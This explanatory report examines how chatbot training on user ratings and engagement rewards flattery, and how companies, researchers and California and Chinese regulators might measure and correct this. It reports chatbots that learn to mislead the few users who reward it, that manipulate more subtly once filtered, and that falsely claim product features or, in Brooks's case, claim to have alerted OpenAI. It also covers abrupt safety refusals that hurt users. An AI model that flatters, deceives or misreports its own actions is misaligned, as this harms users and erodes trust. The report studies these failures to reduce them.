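Companies also combine user feedback with other training signals. In Meta's experiment, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. But in experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot still learned much of the harmful behaviour even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

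Some of the other signals can also encourage agreement. Companies sometimes use AI models as judges during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that played down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly selected values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

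Users can also influence training without rating anything. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 partly on web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. Their choices about what to share acted as a reward that nobody had designed and that could conflict with safety training.

Checks before release can stop a harmful version from reaching users. In Slingshot's simulations, rewarding the chatbot for agreeing made users reveal less, so the company did not release that version. When a change had a clear effect in both simulations and live tests, the simulations had predicted the right direction in 86% of comparisons.

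A check can also miss harm that affects only a few people. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model that had learned to mislead 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training. To detect this harm, a company would have to test how its chatbot treats those particular users, and the company may not know who they are.

Nobody has clearly observed the whole loop in a released chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* mentions feedback loops as one possible cause of the rise in risky conversations among those that Claude users rated, but its data cannot separate the effect of feedback loops from other possible causes.

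### Harm without retraining

In the loop that Dohnány and colleagues described, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's suspicions within a conversation, so no retraining is needed. Similarly, in real conversations that *Who's in Charge?* flagged for a risk of distorting beliefs, the risk usually increased as the conversation went on.

Memory can have a similar effect. Many chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that called for disagreement or caution, written as if from invented users. The models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came directly before the message. Adding earlier conversation also increased agreement, even when it came from a different invented user. Adding a long analytical text slightly reduced agreement, so the length of the added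 text doesn't explain the increase.

A chatbot could become more agreeable towards someone the longer they use it, even if its maker ignores every rating. This change affects only that person, and might disappear if they clear the chatbot's memory. But a change made through training affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who join after the users who caused it have left.

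## How can the measurements be corrected?

A company can remove some of the distortion by changing how much each message or person counts in the data it already has. This costs little, but it depends on assumptions about people who quit or never gave a rating. Testing those assumptions requires new data, such as surveys of people who quit and experiments that randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not.

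### Count people instead of messages

User weighting counts each person equally, however much they write. For the hypothetical chatbot that keeps its harmed users, this cuts support for the flattering reply from 59% to 47%, so the candid reply wins. The company only needs to average each user's votes before adding them up, or pick one conversation per user at random, as Xiu and colleagues did with Apple's voice assistant.

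This assumes that each account belongs to one person. Someone with three accounts counts as three people, and a family that shares an account counts as one.

Counting each user once can also hide how serious a problem is, because someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may be in more trouble than someone who opens it once a week. Publishing the shares of both users and messages that show a problem, as OpenAI did for signs of distress in October 2025, gives some idea of how concentrated it is.

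User weighting can't correct for the absence of people who have quit. In the version of the example where harmed users leave quickly, only five of the 483 remaining users are harmed. Flattery gets about 40% of the vote whether the company counts messages or people, although 45% of everyone who started preferred it.

### Weight the people who remain

Inverse probability weighting tries to make up for the people who left. It counts each remaining person more heavily the less likely someone like them was to remain. Where harmed users tend to stay, 73.5% of them are still using the chatbot after six months, compared with 53.1% of unharmed users. Dividing the number remaining in each group by its survival rate restores the original numbers:

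74 ÷ 0.735 ≈ 100 harmed users

478 ÷ 0.531 ≈ 900 unharmed users

Each remaining harmed user now counts as 1.36 people and each unharmed user as 1.88. Support for flattery returns to 45%.

This correction works only because the example gives each group's quitting rate. To calculate those rates, a real company would need to know which users the chatbot had harmed, including those who had left, which is what it is trying to find out. If it used its overall survival rate of 55% for everyone, it would weight all users equally and support would stay at 47%.

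The company could instead estimate survival from things it recorded early on, such as each user's age and the subjects they discussed. Suppose that 80% of harmed users and 20% of unharmed users talk to the chatbot late at night in their first week. The company calculates one survival rate for late-night users (59%) and another for everyone else (54%), and weights people accordingly. The estimated share of users who are harmed falls from 13.3% to 12.6%, but the true figure is 10%. Late-night use is a fairly good warning sign, but adjusting for it removes only about a fifth of the error because most late-night users are unharmed.

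The method assumes that among people who look alike in the company's records, those who quit were doing as well as those who stayed. This assumption is hard to rely on if few of people's initial characteristics predict who will develop a problem, as *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* suggests.

Large weights also make the result unreliable. If 40% of harmed users quit each month, each of the five who remain after six months represents about 21 people. If one of them changed their mind, the overall result would move by two percentage points. Weighting also can't restore a group with nobody left in the data, such as users who have died.

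### Reweight ratings by topic

Ratings have a similar problem, because users leave most replies unrated. Morandi and Viswanathan propose sorting conversations into topics and then calculating

overall quality = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + π₃q₃ + …

where π is a topic's share of all conversations and q is the share of its answers that satisfied the user. Suppose coding makes up half of a chatbot's conversations but 80% of its ratings, and that users approve of 60% of the coding answers they rate and 90% of the others. The raw approval rate is 66%. Giving each half of the conversations equal weight raises it to 75%.

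In its simplest form, the method assumes that within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. Suppose 1,000 conversations about relationships receive 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Perhaps 500 users were satisfied, and 8% of each group gave a rating. Or perhaps 800 were satisfied, and 5% of them gave a rating, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied. The company can't tell these cases apart from the ratings alone, because it has only two numbers, the number of ratings and the share that are positive, and three unknowns: the share of users who were satisfied and how often each group gives ratings.

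Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on about 10,000 replies that GPT-4 had already scored. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as they were to rate a good one.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True figure | 62% |
| Average of the ratings | 26% |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | 38% |
| Topic reweighting | 36% |
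| Topic reweighting plus assumptions about who gives ratings | 55% |

The last method started from the assumption that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users rate about 2.5 times as often. Its estimated range was wide, from 38% to 72%, but included the true figure. When the simulated users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers within a topic, the same assumptions led to an estimate that was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a simple average.

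A company can't choose between these methods by checking which one fits its ratings best. Topic reweighting predicted the visible ratings almost as well as the most accurate method, but its estimate was 26 points off the true figure. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged. That set would need to include conversations that originally received no rating.

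The assumption that unhappy users rate more often suits a coding assistant, but the opposite may be true of people who are grateful for replies that harm them. The method also left out nearly half the conversations in the test dataset because they didn't fit any topic well, and it could easily drop a conversation about a user's private theory of physics.

### Report a range

If a company cannot tell why people left, it can report the lowest and highest figures that its data allow. In the example, 552 of the original 1,000 people remain, and about 257 of them prefer the flattering reply. The company doesn't know which reply the other 448 prefer, so support for flattery among the original 1,000 could be anywhere from 26%, if none of them prefer it, to 71%, if all of them do.

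| Assumption about the people who left | Support for the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| None | 26–71% |
| Between 30% and 60% of them prefer flattery | 39–53% |
| They like flattery no more than those who stayed | 26–47% |

The last assumption is plausible if flattery helps keep people using the chatbot. This assumption is enough to show that most of the original users prefer candour. Readers who doubt the assumption can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

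Without assumptions about the missing people, the range of possible results is as wide as the share of people missing. In the study of the mental-health chatbot Clare, 85% of active users were missing after four weeks, so a range for the share who improved would span 85 percentage points. Schäfer and colleagues repeated their analysis using every available answer, including those from people who later dropped out, and most results were in the same direction. But that method assumes people's earlier answers account for any link between how they were doing and whether they left.

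Correct weighting also doesn't make approval a measure of benefit. In the example, the 45% who prefer flattery include 90 people it harms. To learn whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse off, a company has to measure how they are doing.

### Follow the people who quit

Researchers can survey a group of users and follow up with all of them later, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using it.

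People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later. The odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity, a score that combined time spent with how attached people felt. The analysis of who quit did not include well-being, so it doesn't show whether people who were doing badly left sooner. The researchers have the data to check this, at least among those who answered both surveys.

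People who were more engaged with chatbots after a year tended to spend less time with others in person and have lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start. The researchers counted the 108 quitters as having no engagement, but excluding them gave similar results. The associations were small, and either engagement or well-being could have affected the other because the second survey measured both at the same time.

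Dropout could still distort these results. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to answer the second survey, while those who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to do so. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but some of that fall may be due to a change in who replied.

The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which first estimates each person's chance of responding and then adds a term to the analysis of well-being:

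λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here z is a score for how likely the person was to respond, Φ(z) is the estimated chance that they would, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. λ is about 0.29 for a person with an 84% chance of responding and about 1.53 for a person with a 16% chance. If respondents' well-being rises or falls with λ after accounting for everything else in the analysis, this suggests the unmeasured reasons for responding are related to well-being.

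Unlike inverse probability weighting, this method can account for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. It works best with a variable that affects whether people respond but not how they feel. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, the website where they were recruited. This is a sensible choice, though someone who does hundreds of paid surveys may also be short of work or money, which could affect how they feel.

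The study also missed people who quit early. Every participant had used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. A better study would recruit people in their first week of use, as epidemiologists do when they follow patients from their first dose of a drug.

### Exit surveys, population surveys and health records

A company could ask people why they are leaving when they cancel a subscription or delete an account. But many people just stop opening an app, so it would also need to contact a random sample of inactive users and pay them to reply. Even if only half of the 448 people who left the example chatbot answered, the range for flattery would shrink from 45 percentage points to about 22.

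Exit surveys that ask people why they left depend on those people understanding what happened to them. Someone who blames loneliness for their bad sleep won't name the chatbot as the cause. The surveys would be more informative if they also asked how people have been sleeping, and if current users were asked the same question.

Surveys of the general population can reach people who have quit, switched to a competitor or never started. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people seemed more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this seemed to make them lonelier over time. The study is some of the best evidence that distress and use reinforce each other, but the researchers did not control who used a chatbot, so other changes in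 people's lives could have contributed to these results.

Surveys are usually too small to study the most serious harms. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, so a survey of 5,000 users would include three or four such people. People in hospital are also unlikely to answer.

With users' consent, researchers could link chatbot records to health records to see who had gone into hospital or died after their last message. The study would have to be large. If one person in 1,000 normally enters hospital with psychosis each year, 10,000 users would have about ten admissions a year if the chatbot had no effect, and about 20 if it doubled the risk. Requiring consent would also bias the sample, because people who believe they are under surveillance are unlikely to agree.

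### Donated logs are selected too

Researchers outside the companies often ask users to donate their conversations. For an earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and offered them an extra $20 for their chat logs. Only 237 donated, and they chose the 4,664 conversations themselves.

The logs showed companionship use that the survey had missed. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of the people who donated logs shared at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

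The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) shows that people with lower well-being were more likely to donate their chat logs, after adjusting for other differences. Donated logs may therefore contain more signs of distress than a random sample would.

The supplement is inconsistent about how intensively donors used chatbots. Its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate than lighter users who were otherwise similar, but the text below says that donors had higher intensity. Both could be true if the text describes a comparison without adjustments. This invented example shows how, with 100 people who are open about themselves and 100 who are reserved:

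| | Heavy users who donate | Light users who donate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Reserved | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Heavy users donate less within each group but more overall, because most of them are open people, who donate more. But the text cites the adjusted table as its source, so it may be a mistake.

The researchers also used a Heckman correction here, but they estimated who would donate using only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used Character.AI, leaving out well-being and intensity. The analysis of well-being included all four of these variables, so none was used only to predict donation, as completed Prolific tasks were in the later study. The correction therefore depends heavily on the assumption that unmeasured influences follow a bell curve.

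The survey and the logs may have produced different results on heavy use partly because people who donated their logs differed from those who didn't. Among all 1,131 people, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27). In the analysis based on donors' logs, the association was slightly negative and not statistically significant (−0.08). The smaller sample and the different measure of companionship could also explain the gap. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being in both the survey and the logs, so that finding depends less on who donated.

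Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates the evidence from this research. The study surveyed people only once, so unhappy people may have been more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. It also found no sign that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger for people with few close friends or relatives.

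### Take the chatbot away at random

Randomly assigning people to either stop or keep using a chatbot avoids many of these problems. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so later differences between them probably come from stopping.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports such an experiment. The 2,895 participants used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant, had used it for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. All were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers split them into two groups with similar mixes of heavy and light users and of new and long-standing accounts. A Chrome extension then blocked AI assistants for one group and recorded anyone who sent a message anyway.

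People who had to stop using ChatGPT became less lonely and socialised more. This is stronger evidence than the OpenAI and MIT trial provides, because everyone in that trial used ChatGPT. It is also evidence on whether harmed users stay, because these people had been using ChatGPT regularly for at least a month, apparently without noticing that it was making them lonelier, or without minding enough to quit.

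That doesn't mean they were worse off overall. Someone might accept feeling slightly lonelier in return for finishing work an hour earlier. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, so those who had may have expected to feel better or made an effort to see friends.

The experiment probably missed some of the most attached users, since anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part. It also missed people who had already quit. A browser extension can't detect messages sent from a phone app, so some people may have used ChatGPT more than the records show. To keep the comparison fair, researchers have to count people who broke the rules in their assigned group, since those who could not stay away may differ from those who could. Researchers can also use when people gave in to measure how hard they find it to stop.

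Researchers can also randomly assign how a chatbot behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. A company could do this on a larger scale by keeping a random group of users on its old model for a year and surveying both groups, including people who leave. As a rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. Changes to social media feeds typically shift well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 6,400 people per group, which is large for an academic study but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

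Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause psychosis, and suddenly taking away a companion chatbot may hurt someone who depends on it. To reduce that second risk, they could let people cut down gradually and offer them other support. Even then, experiments will mostly measure common, moderate effects. Studying rare crises requires health records or careful investigation of individual cases.

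### The cost to privacy

Most of these methods require tracking people over time, and some link private conversations to health information, so a leak could do serious damage. In the Character.AI study with donated logs, the conversations in which people disclosed most about themselves often involved emotional distress (60.8%), and some involved suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or drug and alcohol use (17.5%).

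Donors exported their logs on their own computers and could remove sensitive passages before sending the logs to the researchers. But they may remove the passages that would reveal harm. A language model on the researchers' own servers then summarised the conversations, so the researchers did not have to send the raw text to another company.

Protecting privacy can also make it harder to find people who have quit. In the year-long study, the researchers collected no identifying information and could contact participants only through Prolific. By the second survey, about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. These people made up around 95% of those who did not return, so most of the dropout was unrelated to Character.AI. Collecting contact addresses and storing them apart from the survey answers would probably have kept more people in the study.

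Deleting accounts creates a similar problem. If people who quit erase their data, as they should be able to, the remaining records gradually come to cover only the people who stayed. A company can reduce this problem by saving anonymous totals beforehand, such as how many people joined each month and how many were still active six months later. For more detailed data, it would need to ask a group of new users for permission to track them over time.

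### What outside researchers can see

Companies have most of the relevant data, but they also have a financial interest in the results. The researchers in both Character.AI studies had no access to the company's records of changes to its models or moderation. If Character.AI made its characters more affectionate between the two surveys, the researchers could not tell whether that change or longer use had made people more attached.

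The Clare study shows one way to divide the work. The platform automatically recorded calls and messages, while researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin collected and managed the study data. The company that owns Clare had no access to their anonymised dataset, but it kept some technical details of the chatbot secret, which makes the results harder to apply to other products.

Outsiders could learn much of what they need without reading anyone's conversations. A company could publish the dates of major model changes and the quitting rates for each month's new users, broken down by how heavily they used the chatbot at first. When it reports the share of users who show signs of distress, it could also report how many messages those users send compared with the average user. OpenAI left this comparison out of its October 2025 figures.

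## How can training and product design be corrected?

Better measurements protect users only if companies act on them. Companies can change which feedback they train on, which versions they release, and how easy the product is to leave. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from small or simulated tests. Laws in California and China now require a few of these changes.

### Cap each person's influence

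A company that trains on users' ratings can limit how many it accepts from any one person, so that heavy users don't outvote everyone else. In the invented chatbot that keeps its harmed users, flattery wins 59% of the votes when every message counts. If the company accepts at most 20 ratings a day from each person, harmed users lose half their votes, but flattery still wins with 52%. With a limit of 15, it gets 49% and loses. A limit that is too high may therefore leave flattery winning, and the company can't work out how low to set it without knowing who is being harmed.

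Caps on each user's feedback also discard useful information. A few programmers who rate hundreds of replies may be the only source of feedback on an unusual programming language. A company could keep more of this information by setting a low cap for personal conversations and a higher one for code.

A cap does not stop a chatbot from learning to treat people differently. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot misled only the few users who rewarded it for doing so. Even under a cap, those users' ratings would still be the main evidence about how to answer people like them.

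### Set aside ratings from people in trouble

Software can flag conversations that show signs of crisis, delusion or dependence, and the company can exclude users' ratings of those conversations from training. High ratings from users who were misled would then no longer influence the next version.

Existing tools can detect at least some serious cases. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom the chatbot convinced that the fate of the world depended on him. But Brooks's episode was long and extreme.

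A filter will miss harm that looks like ordinary helpfulness. Suppose a company has ratings from a million conversations, 10,000 of which harm the user. If its filter catches 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it removes 8,000 harmful conversations and 19,800 harmless ones, and leaves 2,000 harmful ones in the training data. Those 2,000 might include a conversation that cheerfully encouraged a hopeless business plan, or one of a hundred pleasant evenings that a lonely person spent with a companion chatbot.

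Training a chatbot on the replies left after filtering out flattery can make its flattery harder to detect. Flattery that the filter misses still earns approval, so the chatbot may learn to flatter in ways the filter doesn't catch. Williams and colleagues found that using another model to screen out problematic replies helped in some of their simulations but led to subtler manipulation in others.

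Deleting the ratings also deletes complaints. If someone in crisis presses thumbs down on a dangerous reply, the company needs to know. Trained reviewers could read the flagged conversations, and their judgement could replace the user's rating. In the example, reviewing 27,800 conversations at ten minutes each would take more than 4,600 hours, and strangers would read about some of the worst moments of people's lives.

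### Ask again when the consequences are known

People usually rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. The rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence.

One proposed remedy is to show the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rate the chatbot. The chatbot gives advice, the user makes a decision, and a second model simulates what happens next. The second model isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing it favourably. The simulation can contain mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

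The researchers trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses, using another model in place of human evaluators. With ordinary training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to users fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the options had it, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the truth.

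The researchers then tested the two kinds of training on 200 people in the shopping task. Participants could ask the chatbot about products before deciding whether to buy one. They scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, their score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase was suitable.

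| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. But a company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

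This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but shopping is an easy case because there is a clear answer to whether a television has 8K resolution. A model simulating whether six months of nightly conversations will leave someone lonelier would have to predict something that researchers still disagree about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, long-running situations will need more adaptive simulations.

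Hindsight also doesn't help someone who still believes what the chatbot told them. A user with a false theory of physics may be just as pleased with it a month later, so somebody else would have to judge the outcome.

For ordinary advice, a company could skip the simulation and ask people a week later whether they sent the message the chatbot drafted and whether they regret it. That would catch some of the regret that Claude's users expressed, but it would miss people who had already quit. Simulation avoids this problem because a simulated user can't quit before giving the second rating.

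### Score replies against written principles

A company can also have a model score replies against written rules, so that the scores don't depend on which users stayed or what they enjoyed. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses this kind of feedback to train a preference model.

Written rules have little effect if other rewards outweigh them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which helps guide its training, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update in April 2025.

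The rules must also be specific enough to score compliance. Adam's Law, a California law on children's use of chatbots, provides useful examples. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging breaks.

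A model could check a single reply for most of these. The law's rule against encouraging reliance on a chatbot for emotional support is harder to apply, because a single reply rarely reveals dependence. The model would need to see the earlier conversations, or at least a summary of them.

Another approach is to score whether a reply leaves the user better able to make their own decision. There seems to be room for improvement, since the preference model tested in *Who's in Charge?* did little to protect users from replies that could distort their beliefs or take over their personal decisions.

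The risk is that the chatbot will lecture people. Someone who only wants help wording a text message may not want questions about what they hope to get from the relationship. The company's idea of a good decision could also replace the user's own.

### Stop rewarding return visits

If a company leaves time spent and return visits out of its training rewards, training rewards the chatbot less for keeping people who would be better off leaving. But return visits can still influence the chatbot if the company uses them to choose which version to release, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. For the change to be effective, the company would also have to leave both measures out of release decisions and staff targets.

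OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong, speaking to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, defended return rates as a sign of usefulness. A company could keep using return rates as evidence for practical tasks, where they are more reliable, and ignore them for companionship and emotional support. However, many people use the same chatbot for both.

### Test for slow harms before release

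In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of the release process. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in A/B tests liked the model. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

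These promises address the failure in the April process, when favourable numbers outweighed the doubts of experienced staff. Their drawback is that blocking an update because it flatters people may also hold back improvements in other areas, such as coding.

Researchers can test how a chatbot treats vulnerable people, without endangering anyone, by having another model play the user. The simulated user might grow more suspicious of colleagues or mention friends less often from one session to the next. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab tested GPT-5 in conversations that imitated mental-health crises and found it significantly better than its predecessor, though it still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose lab also tested GPT-5, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Wong replied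 that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

Those results date from late 2025 and don't describe current models, but they suggest that chatbots are easier to prepare for an obvious crisis than for gradual dependence.

Rare failures take many tests to find. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one long conversation out of 1,000, a company must run about 3,000 long test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Tests with simulated users measure what the chatbot does, but simulated users can't become lonely or attached, so a company would still have to follow real people to learn how the chatbot affects them.

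OpenAI has also suggested letting interested users try some models early and comment on them, which could reveal problems that its own staff miss. But volunteers probably like ChatGPT more than most users do, so they may be poor judges of whether it is too hard to quit.

### Make it easier to leave

Product changes can help people stop even if the chatbot's replies stay the same. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. A companion app can let users say goodbye without pressure, as the wellness app Flourish already did, though this means giving up a little extra conversation.

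The best evidence for time limits comes from social media, where the optional limits that Allcott and colleagues tested reduced use by 16%. Reminders may do less, since many of the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* could describe the risks of their AI companions in detail and kept using them anyway. This led the researchers to question policies that rely on informing users.

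To help people who try to report harm, Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. That might have stopped ChatGPT from falsely telling Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI. Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams appropriately, though he accepts that this would be expensive.

### What California requires

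California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. The second, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but had also discouraged him from telling his family. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, and most of its new duties begin in July 2027.

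| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules on minors protect | Users the company knows are minors | All children the company allows to use the chatbot, or every user if it doesn't determine ages |
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Memory and push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
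| Flattery and emotional reliance | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Outside checks | Annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots |

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), both laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do, so they probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. The two-hour limit applies to a child's combined time on all of one company's chatbots, but the child could switch to another company's after reaching it.

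Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap, because it removes the three-hour reminders in January 2027, six months before its own limits begin. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't need audits until 2032, which probably exempts many specialised companion apps.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, also covers adults. It requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. These reminders are unlikely to help people who are already attached to a chatbot, since many of them know that it is software.

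The final version of SB 243 was weaker than earlier drafts. One draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* reported that lawmakers also dropped a requirement to track how often chatbots started conversations about suicide.

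### Reporting harm to people who have left

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service, not how many people they referred. One person who received 50 referrals would count 50 times. The figure also won't show whether anyone got help, or what happened to people who stopped using the chatbot.

Adam's Law does more to identify harm to former users. Companies must let third parties report incidents involving children, so a parent or friend could report that a child was harmed even if the child had since quit, gone into hospital or died. If a company learns that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. By 2028, the state's attorney general must also open a public channel, not limited to children, for complaints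 about companion chatbots.

These rules depend on somebody linking a harm to the chatbot and reporting it. They do not require a company to contact former users and ask how they are.

### Limits on training with conversations

Neither California law directly addresses training on users' conversations, but Adam's Law allows companies to use children's personal information only to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety, or to comply with the law. "Maintain" could arguably include training the next model, but a strict reading would keep much of what children tell chatbots out of the training data.

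China has gone further in regulating services for adults. Its rules on human-like AI services, issued by five government departments, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to companies operating from abroad.

An earlier draft of China's rules on AI companions would generally have barred companies from training on users' conversations without separate consent, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* At the time, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China used conversations for training by default and let users opt out.

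The departments replaced that draft with final measures on 10 April 2026, after a consultation that closed in January, according to Digital Policy Alert. A summary by GMT8 Press describes a rule against providing users' interaction data to others without explicit consent. Such a rule would not, by itself, stop a company from training its own model on that data.

Requiring consent protects privacy, but it could make the training data less representative. If harmed users of the invented chatbot were twice as likely to consent as everyone else, flattery's share of the votes would rise from 59% to 68%. Something similar may happen in practice, since Character.AI users with lower well-being were more likely to donate their conversations to researchers. People might respond differently to a company's request, so the company would need to check who had agreed.

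### When a safeguard does harm

Safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said ChatGPT's tone changed when its safety system took over an emotional conversation: "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another found that filters interrupted harmless conversations about female sexual health. One participant preferred the fixed disclaimers on Google's Gemini, which didn't change how the chatbot talked.

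Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like abandonment, especially to someone with nobody else to talk to. They propose a more gradual approach, in which the chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. When a crisis arose, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain in plain language why it couldn't continue, and then offer a few safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.

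They present the proposal as a hypothesis to test, based on counselling theory and users' accounts. Their suggested closing words could also encourage dependence, because they invite the user to come back and continue with what is working. That invitation may comfort someone after a single bad night, but it may give someone who already talks to the chatbot every night another reason to return. A company could test the proposal by randomly assigning users to one of the two kinds of refusal and contacting all of them a week later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot.

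Checking users' ages introduces errors. According to Eichen and Leong, California's proposed rules would let companies estimate age from a person's face or ask for government identification, but not rely only on the age users give. If the software mistakes an adult for a child, that adult could lose access after two hours and have to hand over more personal information to get it back.

### What about adults who want this?

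Many adults value these conversations and don't want a company or government to decide that the conversations harm them. Most of the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* wanted some restrictions but not a ban. Some supported age restrictions because they thought adults, unlike children, could steer a conversation away from trouble.

The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A compulsory time limit stops adults from doing something they have chosen to do, whereas a rule against chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye restricts only the company and leaves users free to keep talking.

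Removing flattery is harder to judge, because some people like it and say so. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the flattering chatbot objective about as often as the critical one, so many people who prefer it may not realise they are choosing flattery. A company could tell users plainly that a friendly style agrees with them more often, show them examples, and let them decide. If most still chose it, the case for removing it would be weaker. That wouldn't settle whether to remove it for someone in the middle of a delusion, who may be unable to use the warning.

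### The commercial cost

Companies may lose users by fixing these problems. After six months, the invented chatbot that loses its harmed users has about an eighth fewer users than the one that keeps them. A loss that size would be unwelcome to a company like OpenAI, which in late 2025 was trying to increase its daily users by 5%.

The example exaggerates the cost by assuming that the chatbot harms one person in ten. A stronger commercial pressure comes from the many ordinary users who prefer a warmer chatbot and might switch to one.

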